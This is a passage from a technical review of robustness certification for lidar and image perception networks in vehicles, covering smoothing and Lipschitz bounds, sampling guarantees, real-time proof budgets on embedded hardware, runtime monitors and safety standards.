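| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

The paper reports a speed-up of about 600 times, but much of this probably comes from slow statistics code in SegCertify. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so most of the minute was spent on other work. Massena and colleagues say that the statistical test for each pixel adds significant time. A count of votes among 120 samples can take only 121 values, so a small lookup table could replace a million separate tests. The Lipschitz method would then probably be tens of times faster than SegCertify.

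The 60-pass results are also weak because so few passes require a larger σ. With a million pixels, even unanimous votes fail the test at a radius of 0.17 unless σ is at least 0.31. Massena and colleagues had to use a σ of 0.4 with 60 passes, but could use 0.2 with 120.

Their method also accounts for all pixels sharing one budget of change. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the whole image may change by 0.13. Three radii are below 0.13, but their squares add up to 0.0225, more than 0.13² = 0.0169, so an attacker can flip at most two pixels at once. Sorting the pixels by radius gives this count quickly for a whole image.

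The guarantees can still be too weak to use. For a network that finds polyps in endoscope images, the certificate for a radius of 0.1 guaranteed only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

### Guarantees for random changes

Another approach leaves the network as it is and bounds how often it fails on randomly changed inputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply this to segmentation:

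1. They draw 4,000 random inputs from the input set, run the network and enclose the compressed outputs in a convex region.
2. They draw 8,000 more and measure how far each output lies from that region.
3. They widen the region to contain all but at most one of the 8,000.
4. A pixel counts as robust if its original class has the highest score throughout the widened region.

With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random inputs then give outputs inside the region. If more than 0.1% of outputs fell outside, the chance of seeing at most one such output among 8,000 samples would be about 0.3%. The guarantee covers all pixels jointly, so it does not weaken as the image grows.

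The analysis took 5.6 minutes on average for lung scans of 512 by 512 pixels and 18.3 minutes for street images of 720 by 960. A simpler version with 921 samples and 99% coverage took 3.5 minutes on larger street images.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to YOLO, a family of image detectors, in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, and include the final step that removes overlapping boxes. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need over 5,000 GB of memory for such a network. Their method needs 37,000 samples to establish, with 98% confidence, that an object disappears for at most 2% of random changes. Two other sampling methods would need over 11 million and over 100 million samples for the same guarantee.

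Both results depend on the distribution the samples come from. If a scan's rotation is uniform between −1° and 1°, a 99.9% guarantee still allows the network to fail throughout a range 0.002° wide. A 2% failure rate is also high for a sensor that delivers ten scans a second, because it allows one failure every five seconds on average.

### Are these methods independent of dimension?

Hashemi and colleagues found that the number of values allowed to change barely affected their running time, and the 37,000 samples for YOLO do not depend on image size. Each forward pass takes longer on a larger scan, but the number of passes need not grow. However, guarantees often cover less as points are added.

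If a score adds up 300,000 coordinates, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and each coordinate can change by up to 1 cm, the worst combination shifts the score by 3,000 metres. If the changes are independent and uniformly random, the standard deviation of the shift is only 3.2 metres, so the worst case is about 950 standard deviations away. No practical number of random samples will come near it. Missing the worst case may be acceptable for sensor noise, if the assumed distribution is realistic, but not for an attacker or a systematic error.

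Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates cover the worst case, but their radius R limits the combined ℓ2 movement of all the points. If all n points move equally far, each can move only R/√n. A radius of 1 metre allows 12.5 cm per point in a cloud of 64, 2.2 cm in a cloud of 2,048 and 3.2 mm in a scan of 100,000. To certify that scan against every point moving 1 cm, R must be 3.16 metres. Even if 100,000 noisy samples all got the same label, smoothing would then need noise with a standard deviation σ of 83 cm, which would scatter a pedestrian's points over several metres.

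Rotating the whole scan is harder still. A turn of 0.1° moves a point 20 metres away by 3.5 cm, and the combined shift of 100,000 such points has a norm of 11 metres. COMMIT's 0.1° intervals work partly because only one car turns. The segmentation certificates have the same limitation. A radius of 0.17, spread evenly over three colour values for each of a million pixels, lets each value change by about one-fortieth of a brightness step in an 8-bit image.

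Extra points can also help when neighbouring points record the same surface, because a network can average out their noise and tolerate a larger σ. Súkeník and colleagues say that σ needs to grow with the square root of the dimension, which would keep the distance per point constant. But a distant pedestrian may return only 20 points, which leaves little to average.

They also prove a limit on adjusting σ to each input. With 300,000 coordinates and p_A = 0.999, their bound rules out certifying any input whose σ is more than about 0.5% below that of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes a partitioning scheme to reduce the effect of high dimension on smoothing.

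For rotations, it is better to add the noise to the angle, as TPC and 3DeformRS do. The radius is then in degrees, and √n disappears. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends the idea to changes that have no formula. The method finds an input's nearest neighbours in a dataset, computes the main directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along those, so the certificate covers only changes in those directions.

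PointNet's max pooling also allows a tighter Lipschitz bound. If no point moves further than d and the network applied to each point has Lipschitz constant K, each pooled feature changes by at most K·d, however many points there are, and all 1,024 features together change by at most 32·K·d. A bound based on the norm of the whole input is 316·K·d for 100,000 points, which is about ten times looser, and it grows with the number of points.

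## Whether a proof can be finished while the system is running

A lidar delivers a new scan every 100 milliseconds if it turns ten times a second, or every 50 if it turns twenty times. In their 2026 comparison of segmentation networks, Abou Haidar and colleagues call a network real-time if it finishes one scan before the next arrives. They measured speed on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. Even the fastest networks they list miss both deadlines, which leaves no time for a proof.

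### What inference leaves over

On KITTI's dense scans, the fastest network was SalsaNext, which works on range images and took about 109 ms per scan. On the sparser nuScenes scans, HARP-NeXt was fastest at 71 ms. FRNet, the most accurate network on KITTI scans, took 400 ms. These times include preparing the data as well as running the network.

The 2024 benchmark by Abou Haidar and colleagues reports the time for preparing the data, mostly on the CPU, separately from the time for running the network on the GPU. The table gives average times per scan, with preparation time plus network time in brackets.

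| Network | KITTI scan, Orin | nuScenes scan, Orin | KITTI scan, desktop RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalsaNext, half-width image | 84 ms (58 + 26) | 48 ms (26 + 22) | 30 ms (25 + 5) |
| SalsaNext, full width | 109 ms (58 + 51) | 50 ms (23 + 27) | 36 ms (28 + 8) |
| MinkNet | 211 ms (45 + 166) | 146 ms (22 + 124) | 71 ms (22 + 49) |
| SPVCNN | 252 ms (43 + 209) | 169 ms (22 + 147) | 85 ms (26 + 59) |
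| WaffleIron, 48 layers | 1,847 ms (381 + 1,466) | 527 ms (114 + 413) | 370 ms (232 + 138) |

Only the half-width SalsaNext meets the 100 ms deadline on the Orin, with an average of 16 ms to spare on KITTI scans and 2 ms on nuScenes scans. Tracking, planning and braking also need time. Some scans finish late because the times vary, with a standard deviation of up to 10%. If the times are normally distributed, up to 3% of KITTI scans and about a third of nuScenes scans would miss the deadline.

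The Orin takes two to five times as long as the desktop computer overall, but the GPU part can take more than ten times as long. Most published GPU proof times were measured on desktop or server cards, so the same proofs would probably take much longer in a car.

The CPU can prepare one scan while the GPU works on the previous one. For the full-width SalsaNext, this would allow up to 17 scans per second, but each scan would still take 109 ms to process. Running proofs in parallel could likewise keep up with the scans, but each result would still arrive late. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 ms and 14 metres in a second.

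### Proofs before release, after an update and on the road

A developer can run proofs on a test set before releasing a network, repeat them after each update, or run one on every scan while the car drives. Proofs on different scans are independent, so a developer can easily split offline work among processors. The table shows how long the proofs take for a test set of 10,000 scans.

| Time per proof | One processor | 100 processors | Processors needed for a 12-hour run |
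|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1 |
| 1 minute | 6.9 days | 1.7 hours | 14 |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 4.2 days | 834 |

Before a release, a team can run proofs that take an hour each. A proof about the old weights does not apply to new ones, so if a team updates its network daily and wants results by morning, about a minute per scan is more realistic. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) would also require a new certificate when the conditions of use change. A proof run on the road must finish within 100 ms.

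Existing verifiers need about a minute for one object of 64 points. For a whole KITTI scan, the earlier extrapolation from MaxLin's times gave about 26 hours. At that speed, 10,000 scans would take 30 years on one processor and three and a half months on 100. This is a small test set, since a 10 Hz lidar records that many scans in 17 minutes.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied offline proof to a simple input set. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, then computed how far fog, night or low sun could shift the steering. For each camera position, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one and covered every blend of the two, so the input set had only one free parameter. On one road, the calculation for 133 positions took minutes on one GPU.

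At 20 miles per hour, the allowed steering error is about 0.84°, which would take the car out of its lane if it lasted about 1.9 seconds. One network steered worst at an intermediate level of image degradation, so checking only the clear and fully degraded images would have passed it.

Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can also exploit rounding differences between the verified model and the car's computer by hiding behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment environment.

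### Taylor3D and GPU proofs against the deadline

Taylor3D takes roughly 43 ms to compute bounds on the input for a KITTI scan. That fits within 100 ms, but it excludes the network and was measured on a server processor. The next table accounts for the network and the weaker hardware, using a PointNet classifier as the example.

| Step, for 120,000 points | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor3D, one 2° range of rotation, server CPU | 43 ms | Interpolated from measurements |
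| Taylor3D, Orin CPU | about 90 ms | Estimate, assuming half the speed |
| Backsubstitution through PointNet, V100 GPU | about 46 s | Estimate from GPUPoly's speed on images |
| Backsubstitution through PointNet, Orin GPU | over 2 minutes | Estimate, assuming a third of the speed |

The CPU factor comes from the 2024 benchmark, in which preparing a KITTI scan took roughly twice as long on the Orin as on the desktop. The GPU factor is the approximate ratio of the two chips' peak arithmetic rates. Larger scans take longer, and covering rotations of up to 10° in either direction requires ten separate 2° ranges.

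Several cores or a GPU could reduce Taylor3D's time further. Its slowest runs should also take close to the average time, because it evaluates the same formula for every point. Bounding the input in real time is therefore plausible, but bounding the network by backsubstitution is too slow, since even the V100 estimate is more than 400 times the deadline.

Forward propagation could come much closer to finishing while the system is running. With a single rotation angle, each neuron has two formulas of two numbers each, and the verifier must handle positive and negative weights separately, so it does about as much computation as eight forward passes. The Orin's 2,048 cores can perform at most about 2.7 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. At that rate, the layers before pooling would take about 53 ms for a KITTI scan. Real code would take longer, perhaps several times longer, but not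 400 times longer.

Precision is the harder problem for this method, since even 3DCertify's tighter backsubstitution certified only 37% of objects at 1,024 points. A proof attempt on a full scan might finish almost in time and still be very likely to return "unknown".

The fast GPU proof times on images need similar corrections. GPUPoly's median time of 34.5 ms is for an input of 3,072 values, and a KITTI scan has 117 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, it would be about 4 seconds on the V100 and 12 seconds on the Orin. Half the inputs take longer than the median, some of them far longer, even though the network was trained to be easy to verify.

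A Lipschitz certificate fits the time budget, but its radius must cover the combined movement of all the points. Smoothing with only 60 passes through the full-width SalsaNext would take about 3 seconds on the Orin.

### What a proof on every scan would tell the car

If proofs were fast enough, the car could respond to a failed one by slowing down, relying more on another sensor or handing over to a simpler controller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, tested whether failed proofs are a useful warning. They estimated each image's robustness radius, the largest change that leaves the network's answer the same, and found that this radius is usually much larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones.

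A binary search finds the radius, with one proof attempt at each step. An exact attempt took 11 seconds on average for a network of about 100 neurons. An approximate attempt took less than one second, and the resulting radii were mostly between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. A system that only compares the radius with a fixed threshold needs one attempt per input.

On a digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy, rejecting every image with an approximate radius below 0.01 caught 75% of the misclassified images but also discarded 3% of the correctly classified ones. For 10,000 ordinary images, this means about 104 justified rejections and 296 false alarms. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 images per category. The method worked less well on a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy, where the radii hardly separated correctly classified images from those altered by one simple attack.

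A 3% false alarm rate would be high for a lidar. At ten scans a second, it would cause a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, though the alarms would probably come in bursts because consecutive scans are similar. At 3DCertify's failure rate for 1,024 points, more than six attempts per second would fail. A system could wait for several failures in a row before reacting, but this would delay its reaction.

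Even a successful proof establishes less on the road than on a test set, where someone has labelled each object. Without those labels, the verifier can prove only that the network's answer is stable throughout the input set, not that it is correct. A network that mislabels a pedestrian as a pole may do so for every small movement of the points. In the digit experiment, a quarter of the misclassified images passed the robustness check.

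Stable errors are likely when the whole scan differs from the training data. In the 2026 study by Abou Haidar and colleagues, SalsaNext's accuracy score on KITTI scans fell from 55.9 to 34.9 in simulated fog. FRNet's fell from 66.0 to 3.4 on scans of Paris from a different sensor. A proof about small movements of the recorded points doesn't cover either change. It also doesn't cover an object that returned no points, because moving the existing points slightly can't replace the missing ones.

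Developers can include some of these conditions in the input set. Ghalan and colleagues did so for fog, but they needed a clear and a foggy image from the same position, which a car on the road does not have. They had first tried a standard fog formula that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but they dropped it because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. Lidar is harder still because fog removes some points and creates false ones, and there is no obvious way to blend two scans with different points.

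Rejecting an answer can also make a system less safe. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train that reads signals with a neural network. A safety shield used the known positions of the signals to stop the train if the network detected no signal where there should be one. With the shield alone, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe. When they added a program that rejected any detection it could not confirm with conventional image processing, the share of safe runs fell to 63.0%.

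The program had removed all the false detections, but also most of the correct ones. In some runs, the train had correctly read a signal as "go" before it changed to "stop". The program rejected the "stop" detection, and the train drove on. When the program no longer checked stop signals, 80.4% of runs were safe. A failed proof could cause the same kind of accident if the system responded by discarding the network's warning.

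### Proving something smaller than the lidar network

Proofs can already finish in time when they cover a small component. In *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) simulated a small wheeled robot with a lidar. Every 0.2 seconds, the verifier POLAR-Express computed all the positions the robot could reach over the next ten steps under its neural controller. If any of these positions overlapped with an obstacle, a backup controller took over.

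The settings the researchers counted as fast enough averaged less than 0.2 seconds per check on a laptop, so individual checks could still be late. Looking further ahead took longer and made the robot more cautious. With 30 steps instead of ten, the share of time under the backup controller rose from 27% to 32%. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves at most 4.4 cm between checks, while a car at 50 km/h would move 2.8 metres.

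The controller network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and only three inputs, the robot's two position coordinates and its heading. Separate software computes these inputs from the lidar scan and locates the obstacles. The proof assumes the software's results are correct, so if the software misses an obstacle, the verifier will approve a path through it.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove something even smaller, in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. They use a barrier function, which is negative in every unsafe state. A satellite that starts with a positive value stays safe if its motion never pushes the function below zero. The function is a neural network with six inputs, three for position and three for velocity.

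Proving this condition for all states took 50 seconds for one network and 253 seconds for another, and a third proof was unfinished after two hours. On a fourth network, the verifier found a violation in 6 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check only the states that the satellite could reach soon. Each check took less than 16 ms on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite receives a new command every 100 ms.

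Henzinger and colleagues' guarantee requires each check to finish within one control interval. Each check must look ahead far enough to cover a fail-safe action plus two more intervals. A vehicle with 100 ms intervals that takes 3 seconds to stop would have to look 3.2 seconds ahead. The reported times are averages, which cannot show that every check finishes on time. Henzinger and colleagues say that checks may take longer when the system is near the edge of the certified region, which is where it has the least time to react.

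Another approach is to do the slow proof once and look up the result while driving. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies this to one module of a robot's controller. Before deployment, a verifier divides the possible inputs into a region where the module is provably safe and a remainder. At run time, a light check determines which part the current input is in, and a shield replaces unsafe actions only in the remainder. This suits modules with few inputs, but dividing up the possible values of 300,000 coordinates is impractical.

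Some designs avoid proofs about the perception network altogether. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, run a conventional lidar algorithm beside the network to catch obstacles that the network misses. The algorithm, Depth Clustering, groups points by their geometry. They proved offline that, under stated conditions, it detects any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

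y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The algorithm takes 40 ms for 169,600 points on a single CPU core of a Jetson Xavier, an older model than the Orin. That is the time for running it, not for proving anything.

The formula also gives a safe speed. Suppose it guarantees that the car detects every relevant obstacle within 40 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car can then stop in time from speeds up to about 19 metres per second, or 69 km/h.

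The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the only response is a full stop, so the car may brake for harmless objects beside its lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use the neural network's lane positions. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if faults in lane detection are independent of faults in obstacle detection. In their simulation, however, one end-to-end network detects both lanes and obstacles, so a fault in shared layers could affect both. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, which excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road.

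In *Certified Control* (2021), Jackson, Richmond and colleagues require the main software to select lidar points as evidence that the path is clear before the vehicle can continue ahead. A separate monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance and that the points cover the lane without large gaps. Selecting the points can take complicated software, but the monitor's check takes only 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand.

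The monitor ran live on a one-tenth-scale car with a 16-beam lidar. When the researchers made the main software wrongly discard the points on some thin cables, the monitor detected the gap and kept the car from continuing. The systems of Yang, Henzinger and both Bansal teams controlled only simulated vehicles.

The monitor can rule out only obstacles that are both taller and wider than the permitted gaps. On this lidar, neighbouring beams are 2° apart, which leaves vertical gaps of 35 cm at 10 metres and 1.7 metres at 50 metres, where a low obstacle could fit between two beams. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Unlike a robustness proof, it checks physical evidence about the road, so a stable mistake by the network cannot pass the monitor's check.

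### What standards and regulators ask for

Ghalan and colleagues name four safety standards relevant to a neural network in a car. ISO 26262 deals with components whose failures engineers can list, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers an autonomous product as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the best-performing driving networks fit these standards least well, because nobody can list all the ways such networks may fail. They offer their bounds as evidence for a safety case, to complement simulation.

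According to Levy and Perl, the EU AI Act requires documentation that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, but does not specify what form the evidence must take. These requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves largely to vehicle and aviation law.

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl report that EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, has a working group on certifying neural networks that coordinates with EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Early work concentrated on formal verification, with the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks as the main example. Levy and Perl consider such proofs intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which is a reasonable limit for the exact methods they discuss, but bound propagation has handled networks with almost a million neurons.

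They recommend statistical tests instead, which work on networks of any size but have difficulty establishing very low failure rates. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples needed. For a failure rate of one in a billion per input and 99% confidence, the inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if none fails. If none fails, a sharper formula requires only 4.6 billion, which would take about a year and a half at 10 ms each. Their preferred tool, RoMA, needs far fewer because it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal curve and extrapolates from it. They acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails.

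One proposal is for the developer to obtain the certificate before release. On the road, a monitor then checks only whether conditions still match those the certificate covers, and brings the car to a safe state if they do not. The system doesn't have to complete a proof for each scan, but the monitor has to recognise heavy snow or fog, possibly from the same sensor data that the weather has degraded.
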